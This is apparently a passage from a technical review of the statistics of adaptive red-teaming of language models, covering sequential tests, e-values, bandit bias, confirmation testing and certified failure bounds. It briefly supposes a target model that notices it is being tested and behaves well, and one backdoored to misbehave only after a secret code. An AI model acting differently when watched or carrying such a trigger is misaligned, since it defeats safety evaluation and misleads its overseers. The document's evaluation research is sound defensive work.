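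Trained policies need the fewest queries at test time. In *Not All Turns Matter*, they averaged 85.0% success over three sets of goals and three targets, compared with 21.7% for the tree search MUSE. The same small model averaged 29.0% before training, so most of its success came from training. These figures leave out the training queries, which would be a lot for someone testing only a handful of goals. Training for longer conversations can also be a poor use of queries, since EMBER gained less per query with each added turn.

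Computerized adaptive testing aims to measure a trait accurately, so it can't be ranked by queries per failure. The comparable measure is the number of queries needed to reach a given standard error. In the earlier safety experiments, ten adaptive items measured as accurately as about 15–23 random ones, not counting calibration, which takes a fixed amount of work, like training.

Several direct comparisons are missing for multi-turn testing. Tempest's experiments didn't compare its tree with independent restarts by the same tester at the same number of queries. In the bandit experiments, the bandit chose among whole strategies but wasn't compared with a tree or a trained policy on the same goals. The trained policies outperformed other attacks on test queries, but the methods weren't given equal budgets that included training. No one has compared adaptive with random selection of calibrated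 conversations, since no set of calibrated conversations appears to exist.

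## Error rates and confidence when tests are chosen adaptively

A tester saves queries by stopping early and by focusing on whatever has worked so far. Both change what the results mean statistically, so it helps to start with a test that does neither.

### A fixed number of conversations

Suppose a tester decides in advance to hold n conversations, starts each one fresh and follows the same policy throughout. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the number of failures X has a binomial distribution:

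P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n conversations fail. With 5 failures in 100 conversations, the obvious estimate of p is 5%, but a true rate of 3% or 8% could easily have produced the same result.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of failure rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 5 failures in 100 tests, it runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The ends are chosen so that 5 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance if the true rate were 11.3%, and 5 or more would have a 2.5% chance if it were 1.6%. Across repeated samples, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate and sample size.

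*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying tests of this kind, including a program for multi-turn conversations. The program links harmful questions with similar meanings in a graph and draws random paths through it. Each path is one conversation, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies to the share of paths that lead to a harmful reply. The interval applies only to paths through that graph, though, and the questions don't depend on the target's replies. A tester that chooses questions based on the replies can use the same interval, as long as its policy stays fixed from one conversation to the next.

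### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a developer wants to announce that a model fails in fewer than 5% of conversations, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing this wrongly. No failures in 59 conversations would be enough, and so would one failure in 93, two in 124 or three in 153, provided the developer picked one of these tests beforehand. Instead, the developer tries the shortest test and moves on to the next one each time the result falls short. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the risks are:

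| Conversations | Failures allowed | Risk if this is the only test | Risk by this point when checking each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Four looks at the data have more than doubled the risk of a false finding, and more looks raise it further. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups that didn't really differ and checked each study 100 times. Stopping at the first conventionally significant result produced a false finding in 37.6% of the studies.

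Red teams have the opposite temptation, which is to stop at the first failure. If the tester then reports one failure divided by the number of conversations held, the average reported rate is

p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

according to a formula in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019). In the retraction example, where random paths fail 5.5% of the time, this comes to 16.9%, about three times the true rate.

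### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to check after every observation without losing control of the error rates. In his sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the tester picks two rates to tell apart, such as 1% and 5%. After each conversation, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the higher rate by their probability at the lower rate. With f failures and c clean conversations, this likelihood ratio is

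Λ = (0.05/0.01)^f · (0.95/0.99)^c

so each failure multiplies it by 5 and each clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.96. The tester accepts the higher rate if Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts the lower rate if Λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues. Here α is the intended risk of accepting 5% when the truth is 1%, and β is the intended risk of the reverse mistake. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19:

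| Failures so far | Accept 5% if clean conversations number at most | Accept 1% once clean conversations reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 111 |
| 2 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 | 45 | 189 |

Therefore, 72 clean conversations in a row are enough to decide in favour of a 1% failure rate over 5%. Two failures are enough to decide in favour of 5%, but only if there were at most six clean conversations as well. It takes about 39 clean conversations to cancel out one failure.

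A fixed-length test needs 181 conversations to keep both risks at 5% or lower. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) needs 113 on average if the true rate is 1%, and 79 if it is 5%. If the SPRT's thresholds are computed exactly, no other test with risks at least as low needs fewer conversations on average at either rate.

Wald's simple thresholds are only approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that these thresholds guarantee only that the two risks add up to at most α + β. In this example the actual risks are 2.9% and 5.0%. The first is lower than intended because a failure multiplies Λ by 5 and often carries it well past 19. A cautious tester can keep each risk within its own limit by using 1/α and β as the thresholds. It then takes a run of 73 clean conversations to reach the lower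 threshold, and two failures reach the upper one only if there have been at most five clean conversations.

The amount of testing depends heavily on the two rates chosen. Distinguishing 1% from 2%, rather than from 5%, raises the clean run needed to accept 1% from 72 conversations to 291. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses the SPRT for driver-assistance systems, criticizes engineers for choosing the second rate arbitrarily even though so much depends on it. If the true rate is 3%, a test of 1% against 5% will still end by accepting one of those two wrong rates.

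### Betting against a hypothesis

The likelihood ratio can also be read as the winnings of a gambler. Suppose someone claims that the failure rate is at most 1%. A tester who doubts it starts with one unit of money and stakes about 4% of it on each conversation, at odds of 99 to 1 that the conversation will fail. A failure multiplies the money by 5, and a clean conversation multiplies it by 0.96, exactly as in the SPRT. If the rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is

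0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1

so the bet is fair, and if the rate is lower, the tester loses on average. Growing rich is therefore evidence against the claim.

Statisticians call the result of such a bet an e-value, meaning a quantity that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The running total over a series of bets is an e-process. Ville's inequality limits how often a true hypothesis can make the tester rich:

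P(the total ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the tester starts with one unit and stops betting when the total first reaches 20. Fair bets can't raise the expected total above one unit. If the chance of reaching 20 is P, then 20 · P is at most 1, so P is at most 5%.

The inequality covers every moment at once, including whichever one a stopping rule picks. The tester can look after each conversation, stop on a hunch or run out of money, and the risk of a false rejection is still at most 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure with 100 looks gave false findings in 2.2% of studies. A second team can also continue where the first one stopped and multiply in its own results. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, call this optional continuation.

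The same idea produces intervals for the failure rate. The tester places a separate series of bets against every possible rate, and rules out a rate once the total from its bets reaches 20. The ranges that remain after each conversation form a confidence sequence. With probability at least 95%, all of them contain the true rate, however long the test goes on.

This protection makes the intervals wider. For normally distributed measurements, a formula in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) gives a confidence sequence that is 67% wider than an ordinary 95% interval after 100 observations and 83% wider after 1,000. A tester who knows the number of conversations in advance should use the ordinary interval.

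An e-process can be valid but useless. A tester who never bets keeps the starting unit and so never rejects any hypothesis, true or false. For this reason, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) treats validity and efficiency as separate properties.

### Which rate an adaptive search measures

So far the tester has adapted only when to stop, and there has been a single rate p to estimate. When the tester also adapts the choice of tests, there is no longer a single rate. In the retraction example, choosing paths at random gives a failure rate of 5.5%, and a search that has found D-D-C gives 30%. Each figure is correct for its own way of choosing messages, and a larger sample wouldn't make them converge.

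Neither rate is the rate among users, unless users choose their messages in one of those two ways. If users took D-D-C once in a thousand conversations, their rate would be 2.03%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a "probabilistic threat model" before testing. This model specifies the distribution of goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success. They find that work on AI red teaming largely lacks such models.

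The failure rate from a search still in progress is harder to interpret. A bandit that starts by choosing messages at random and gradually settles on D-D-C might produce failures in 20% of its conversations. That rate depends on how quickly the bandit happened to learn and when it stopped, so it may not match the failure rate of any fixed way of choosing messages.

Some hypotheses can still be tested when the tester chooses paths adaptively, because they cover every option at once. One example is the claim that each of the eight paths fails at most 5% of the time. If the claim is true, a bet at fair odds for 5% has no expected profit on any path, so the tester can switch paths freely. Each bet only has to be fair given everything that has happened so far. If a failure multiplies the total by 6 and a clean conversation multiplies it by 0.74, the tester would need about a dozen conversations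 on D-D-C, on average, to reach 20 units and reject the claim.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit method built on this principle. The method tests the hypothesis that the system meets a required standard in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of inputs. The auditor can pick any group it suspects, but has to draw the test case at random from within that group. If the auditor wrote the harshest case it could think of, a failure wouldn't be evidence that the group's average falls below the standard.

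Searching also uses up the stake. In the retraction example, twenty clean conversations on other paths would leave the tester with 0.2% of its stake by the time it discovered D-D-C. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the stake among bets that begin at different times, so that some of it is intact when the tester finds a weakness. The test remains valid because a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process.

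They tried the method on a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels. It needed fewer notes to reject the hypothesis than auditors that fixed their sampling beforehand without knowing which categories were weak.

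It is harder to certify that a system has no weakness. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor being used will find a weakness within its budget. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the system passed that auditor's audit. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that did have a weak group.

### Why a bandit's records mislead

A bandit keeps a success rate for each strategy. Shin and colleagues show that the final rates are biased, and that the direction of the bias depends on what the tester adapted.

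Adaptive sampling tends to make measured success rates lower than the true rates. Suppose a strategy works half the time, and the tester tries it once, then tries it again only if the first attempt worked. Half the time, the first attempt fails and the measured rate is 0%. The other half, the first attempt succeeds and the second has an even chance of succeeding, so the measured rate averages 75%. The expected measured rate is therefore 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The bias arises because the tester stops after an unlucky start, leaving the low rate uncorrected, while further trials dilute a lucky start. UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy all have this bias when the tester looks at one strategy, picked in advance, after a fixed number of trials.

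Stopping on a success inflates the measured success rates, and so does choosing which strategy to report based on the results. Suppose eight strategies each work 20% of the time and the tester tries each one ten times. On average, the highest observed success rate will be 39%. Reporting that figure as the strategy's success rate would nearly double the true rate, even with correct arithmetic. Because some biases in adaptive testing raise the estimate and others lower it, the tester can't tell in general whether the figure for the strategy a bandit algorithm selects most often is too high or too low.

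*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the recorded rate still approaches the true one as data accumulates. This doesn't help with a strategy that a bandit abandons after four tries, because the bandit collects no more data on it.

### Weighting by selection probabilities

The P/Q weights used earlier to estimate unseen failures can also correct a failure rate for the adaptive choice of tests. Q, the tester's probability of choosing a test, can change from one conversation to the next.

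Every test in the population needs some chance of selection, and the tester has to know Q, the probability of selecting each test, at the time of the choice. An ε-greedy bandit meets both conditions. Thompson sampling can meet them if the tester estimates Q by repeating the random draws many times. Plain UCB can't, because it always picks the strategy with the highest score and gives every other strategy a probability of zero. A language model that generates its messages freely usually can't either, because nobody knows how likely it was to write each one.

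Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With ε at 10% and D-D-C as the favourite, each of the other seven paths has a 1.25% chance of selection and a weight of 10. Estimating the 5.5% rate to the same precision takes about 3.4 times as many conversations this way as choosing paths at random.

Weighting accounts for how tests are chosen but not for when testing stops. *CELEUS* (2026) combines weighting with betting. Its program picks benchmark items adaptively, forms an estimate at each step that is correct on average given the past, and bets on those estimates to get a confidence sequence for the score on the whole benchmark. The estimates must stay within known limits, which in practice rules out very small selection probabilities.

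### Searching first and confirming afterwards

The simplest remedy is to search by any method, freeze the result and test it on fresh conversations. In the retraction example, a tester might spend 80 conversations finding D-D-C and then run it in 100 new ones. If 30 of those end in a retraction, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 21% to 40%. The interval is valid however the search was done, because it uses none of the 80 search conversations.

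The tester has to fix the strategy and the number of new conversations beforehand, start each conversation from the first message, and make sure the target hasn't changed. To support a claim about new goals, the tester also has to use goals that the search didn't use.

A tester who confirms several strategies at once needs a stricter bound for each. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) discuss the same problem for developers choosing a model's settings in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. The setting with the lowest measured risk may have scored well by chance, so they treat each candidate as a separate hypothesis and control the errors over the whole set. A tester can have 95% confidence in eight intervals together, for example, by calculating each one at 99.4%.

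A confirmation test can measure how well the chosen strategy works or how well the whole procedure of searching and choosing works. With 80 conversations split equally, D-D-C ranks first about 85% of the time, so the procedure would deliver a strategy with an average success rate of roughly 26%, not 30%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for programs that tune prompts on a benchmark. Its method takes a frozen shortlist, repeatedly splits fresh items into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, and averages the results. The resulting confidence intervals are approximate and assume a selection rule that shifts weight smoothly between candidates instead of always taking the top one.

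Confirming a result requires extra data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which tunes the instructions of a safety judge, splits its labelled examples into one part for generating candidates, one for choosing and certifying a candidate, and one for the final test. Clinical trials that pick a treatment halfway through also need extra data, and Brannath and Fischer show how to reduce the amount. The results of the first stage can determine the size of the second, and the final decision can use evidence from both. They also prove that these trial designs are formally equivalent to tests with e-values. A red team could likewise multiply the e-value from its search by the e-value from its confirmation test, provided the first already accounts for the choice among strategies.

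### What each search method can guarantee

A bandit over whole strategies is the easiest search to monitor as it runs, because each strategy has its own success rate and the tester can keep a confidence sequence for each. For the sequences to cover eight strategies together at 95%, a bet against a candidate success rate must grow from 1 unit to 160, instead of 20, before the tester rules that rate out. The bandit's logarithmic regret bound does not limit the target's failure rate.

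Tree search can prove that a failure is possible, but the share of failing branches doesn't measure a failure rate, because pruning and resampling determine which branches exist. A search over a tree of tokens can still give a lower bound on the failure rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the possible replies to one fixed prompt and add up the probabilities of those the judge classifies as harmful. The total is certain not to exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, as the judge defines it, however biased the search is. An upper bound requires the search to account for the rest of the tree as well.

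A trained policy changes throughout training, so its training record mixes results from many versions of the tester. Once training stops, the policy is fixed, and running it on a set of new goals gives an ordinary binomial confidence interval for its success rate. Trained policies are therefore the simplest to certify, although the certificate covers only failures that the policy can find.

| Method | During the search | With fresh conversations afterwards |
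|---|---|---|
| Bandit over strategies | Confidence sequence for each strategy | Interval for the chosen strategy |
| Tree search | Proof that a failure exists | Interval for the best path, replayed from the start |
| Trained policy | No rate for a fixed tester | Interval for the frozen policy on new goals |
| Computerized adaptive testing | Standard error of the trait, if the response model and calibration are right | Check of predicted against observed failure rates |

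All of these statements are about the judge's verdicts, so the judge's errors carry over to them. Kaur shows that the limits on what a benchmark result can prove also apply to adaptive red teaming.

Some published studies use the simpler tools. *Lumos* uses Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of three-turn medical conversations, calculates its intervals by resampling whole scenarios 5,000 times, which keeps the dependent turns of a conversation together.

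Adaptive stopping is also entering practice. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops testing an item or group of items once a Bayesian interval for its score is narrow enough. In nine trial runs on ordinary benchmarks, it would have cut 57–97% of the planned tests with little change in the scores. The interval depends on a statistical model and prior assumptions, so it doesn't have the error guarantee of a confidence sequence. Intervals also shrink quickly when failures are rare, so for estimates below 1% the tool multiplies the width by five before deciding whether to stop.

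Stopping once the estimated failure rate settles can miss rare failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests this rule and found that the estimate usually settles after 20–50 samples per prompt. But if a prompt fails 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples will contain no failures, in which case the estimate will stay at zero throughout.

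As of May 2026, Zhou and colleagues knew of no earlier e-value method for targeted, adaptive audits of AI systems. Their tests used an automated auditor on exam questions, images and clinical notes, not a tester holding a conversation. No published multi-turn attack appears to come with an anytime-valid bound or a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

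## What a search can show about failures it did not find

Suppose a tester holds 300 conversations and the judge finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% that chance is 4.9%, so a tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can rule out rates of 1% or more. After n clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

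This is the no-failure case of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. It takes about 3,000 clean conversations to get the bound down to 0.1%.

The bound covers only conversations drawn the same way as the tester's. Suppose in the retraction example only D-D-C can cause a failure, and the tester always opens with C. None of the 300 conversations will fail, and the tester can correctly say that fewer than 1% of conversations that open with C fail. But if users pick paths at random, 3.75% of their conversations will fail.

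The bound also assumes that the conversations are independent. Kaur gives the standard correction for tests that come in families of m similar items. If results within a family have a correlation of ρ, n tests are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the 300 conversations come from 12 scenarios with 25 conversations each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 88 independent conversations, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.4%.

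### From a clean search to a safe system

A developer who calls a system safe because a strong search found nothing relies on five premises:

1. The judge would have recognised a failure.
2. The search would probably have produced a failure if the system were unsafe.
3. Users' conversations are no more dangerous than those in the search.
4. The system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.
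5. Any failure rate too low for the search to detect is low enough to accept.

The judge is the easiest part to check. If it catches 90% of failures, 300 clean verdicts put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the true failure rate, instead of the 1% a perfect judge would give. But the 90% may not hold for a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

The number of messages in a search is a poor guide to whether it would have found a failure. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because the messages aren't independent. Let q1 be the chance that the campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. A campaign that finds no failure multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by (1 − q0)/(1 − q1). With q1 = 90%, this factor is 9 if q0 is 10%, but only 1.5 if q0 is 85%. A fixed benchmark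 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give a factor of 9 in favor of a model failing once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

These values of q1 and q0 are only illustrative. To measure q1, the tester has to run the same campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

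The search may also differ from users' conversations. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The mismatch is harmless if the search is harder on the system than users are, but a search can also be easier, as the example of the tester who always opens with C shows. Comparing a search with real attacks is even more difficult, because no large public collection of attackers' messages seems to exist.

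If a target can recognise tests, finding no failures is limited evidence of safety, however long the search runs. Suppose an unsafe target has a 20% chance of noticing the test and behaving well throughout. The search then has at least a 20% chance of finding no failures in an unsafe target, so a search that finds none can raise the odds of safety by at most a factor of five.

The last premise depends on scale. At a million conversations a day, a failure rate just under 1% means almost 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in a million still means one a day on average.

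An attacker's chance of success also depends on how much progress is lost after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks that an AI agent must complete in several steps, when the developer has tested each step separately. Suppose each of four steps works 10% of the time and the agent has 20 attempts, each at a single step. The agent completes the task about 0.15% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start, and 13% of the time if it keeps its progress.

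What a search with no successes can show therefore depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt. From ten unsuccessful tests of each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can say with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing all four is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, if each failed attempt erases all earlier progress. The limit falls to 10 attempts if the attacker keeps that progress, as an attacker who can resubmit a saved conversation does. Both limits assume that no step is ever more likely to succeed in use than in the test, whatever happened before it, and the test doesn't check this.

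### What more data can settle

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions from an evaluation. The test has to be large enough, its inputs have to represent real use, and the results have to generalise beyond the particular prompts. Running more tests of the same kind helps meet only the first condition.

For size, the requirement has a simple formula. Suppose the question is whether a model fails at rate p or at half that rate. Clean tests multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by [(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]^n, so improving the odds by a factor F takes about 2 ln(F)/p tests:

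| Claim after a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds improve by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 95% confidence that the rate is below p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds improve by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds improve by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The factor a developer needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the factor is 100. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a feasible maximum. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, that many tests without a failure can't double the odds, so Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

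Clean results also become less informative relative to failures as failures get rarer. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. Exactly one failure is still 7 times as likely at 0.5%, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five. At rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, while exactly one failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

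Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of them are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none can rule out 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, one of the suites. Comparing two models is harder. The suites have only a 15–59% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would take nearly 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumed these failure rates, and two of the suites don't measure harmful replies at all, so the audit checks the suites' size, not their quality.

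Reporting is easier to fix. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents described how strongly the results depended on one another.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A query that produced no failure may still have had some chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value among many more queries.

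The method comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as floods. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit the failure about 1.7% of the time.

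Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by forecasting the probability of one specific harmful output. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

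The forecasts can also guide a search. Using them to decide whether to spend a budget on a cheap tester or an expensive one led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the tester that was usually better.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how the method can fail even when attackers don't adapt. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a separate, more dangerous type, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of that type while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The line is then fitted only to the less dangerous queries.

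Later work has mainly made the elicitation probabilities easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that harmful replies become common, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. The method took 10–20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator whose results could be used in the same forecasts.

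Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% with one reply per request to 74.0% with 10,000. This figure is very sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

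### How many samples before an unsafe reply

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many replies it will take to get an unsafe one from a given prompt. Their method gives each new prompt its own lower bound, whereas a Kaplan-Meier curve describes a whole group of goals. A bound of 200 means the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than the 200th.

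The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses fresh data to correct a model's predictions:

1. Train a model to predict the number of samples from the prompt.
2. Sample replies to a separate set of prompts, and measure how often the predictions were too high.
3. Lower the predictions until at most 10% are too high, and apply the same correction to new prompts.

The new prompts have to come from the same distribution as the old ones. The tester also has to set the maximum number of samples for each prompt before seeing any replies, so it can't extend a run that looks promising. Successive replies to the same prompt can depend on one another. An "attempt" could therefore be a whole conversation with a tester that learns from its failures, as long as the tester works the same way on new goals.

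Davidov and colleagues tried the method on 99,442 sentence openings with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and used an automatic toxicity classifier as the judge. The bounds held for close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget they tested.

The formal guarantee is weaker than that result. With 20,000 prompts for the correction, all sampled up to their planned maximum, the theorem guarantees about 87% coverage, with 95% probability. If some prompts had only a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, the guarantee would fall to 72%. The 90% is also an average over all prompts, so a developer can't expect the same reliability for just the prompts with the highest bounds.

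### Certifying a single prompt

Certification proves bounds on the probability of failure instead of forecasting it. Nazeri and colleagues' token-tree search proves a lower bound on the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, which gave an upper bound of 5.2%. With the same number of generated tokens, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The true value could be anywhere in between, so the test shows that the model can give a harmful reply to this prompt, but not that it rarely does.

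*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. Its program always extends the most likely unfinished reply. The total probability of the harmful replies found so far is the lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the safe replies found so far is the upper bound. On a toxicity test, the average bounds were 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B, and 68% and 97% for Gemma-3-12B.

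These intervals are far too wide to certify that a failure is rare, even for replies of at most 32 tokens. Like other token-tree searches, the program also needs token probabilities, which company APIs usually don't provide.

Wadhwa and colleagues also combined proved bounds with random sampling of prompts. On a privacy test, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a defined population had more than a 10% chance of leaking an email address. This held for all five models.

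### Certifying a conversation

The obvious way to bound the chance that a whole conversation stays safe is to multiply the bounds for single turns. Let p be the lowest chance that a turn stays safe, over every safe history and every message the tester may send. The chance that k turns in a row stay safe is then at least p^k. If p is 0.99, this bound is 0.90 after ten turns and 0.61 after fifty. If p is 0.95, it is 0.60 after ten.

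An average of p over typical histories isn't enough. In the retraction example, turns chosen at random are safe 98.2% of the time on average, which would suggest that 95% of conversations are safe, but only 70% are safe when a tester uses D-D-C. The worst-case product is too low. It applies the worst final turn's 70% rate to all three turns, even though the first two are always safe, and gives 0.7^3 = 34%, half the true figure.

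The decay is sometimes real, and *TRACE* gives a matching upper bound on safety. If every turn has at least a 1% chance of failing, whatever came before, at most about 90% of ten-turn conversations can be safe. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) prove that no general method can give a better bound than the product, because the product is exact for some systems, so they add assumptions about how conversations behave.

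One assumption is that conversations fall into groups of similar states, called modes, and that most of the danger lies in moving between them. Suppose a turn is safe at least 98% of the time if it stays within a mode and at least 70% of the time if it changes mode. If the tester can change mode only three times in twenty turns, the probability that the whole conversation is safe is at least 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 = 24%. But a real tester can change mode on every turn by changing the subject, which lowers the bound to 0.7^20 = 0.08%.

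The other assumption, called safety persistence, is that with probability at least β, a turn stays safe and also keeps a set share of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of β^k, which Liu and colleagues describe as an improvement whenever β is greater than p. But β can't be greater than p, because a turn is never more likely to meet both conditions than to stay safe. Their estimates for Llama 2, 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, must reflect estimation error.

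They tested the combined method on six models:

| Model | Turns | Certified chance of staying safe | Measured under scripted escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |

The formal guarantee covers only testers whose messages differ from a reference message by at most five characters. Crescendo doesn't stay within that limit, and neither would a human attacker. The measured figures stayed above the certified ones, but they came from fixed templates with small edits, so they don't show that the bound would hold for an adaptive tester.

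### What replies alone cannot establish

A tester with black-box access sees only the target's replies, and a system that fails on the next message could have given the same replies so far. If a target misbehaves only after a secret ten-digit code, for example, a million different guesses have a 0.01% chance of finding it. Without further assumptions, no number of clean conversations can prove that failures are impossible or put an upper bound on the failure rate of the worst conversation.

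Testers with access to a random sample of real conversations can bound the average failure rate among users, as long as the users and the system stay the same. With access to token probabilities, they can prove bounds for a particular prompt or saved conversation, but not for ones they haven't thought of.

Restricting what users can send changes the problem more. If the eight paths of the retraction example were the only possible conversations, 505 conversations without a failure on each path, or 4,040 in total, would bound every path's failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If users could choose from ten fixed messages on each of five turns, the same bound would require about 144 million conversations.
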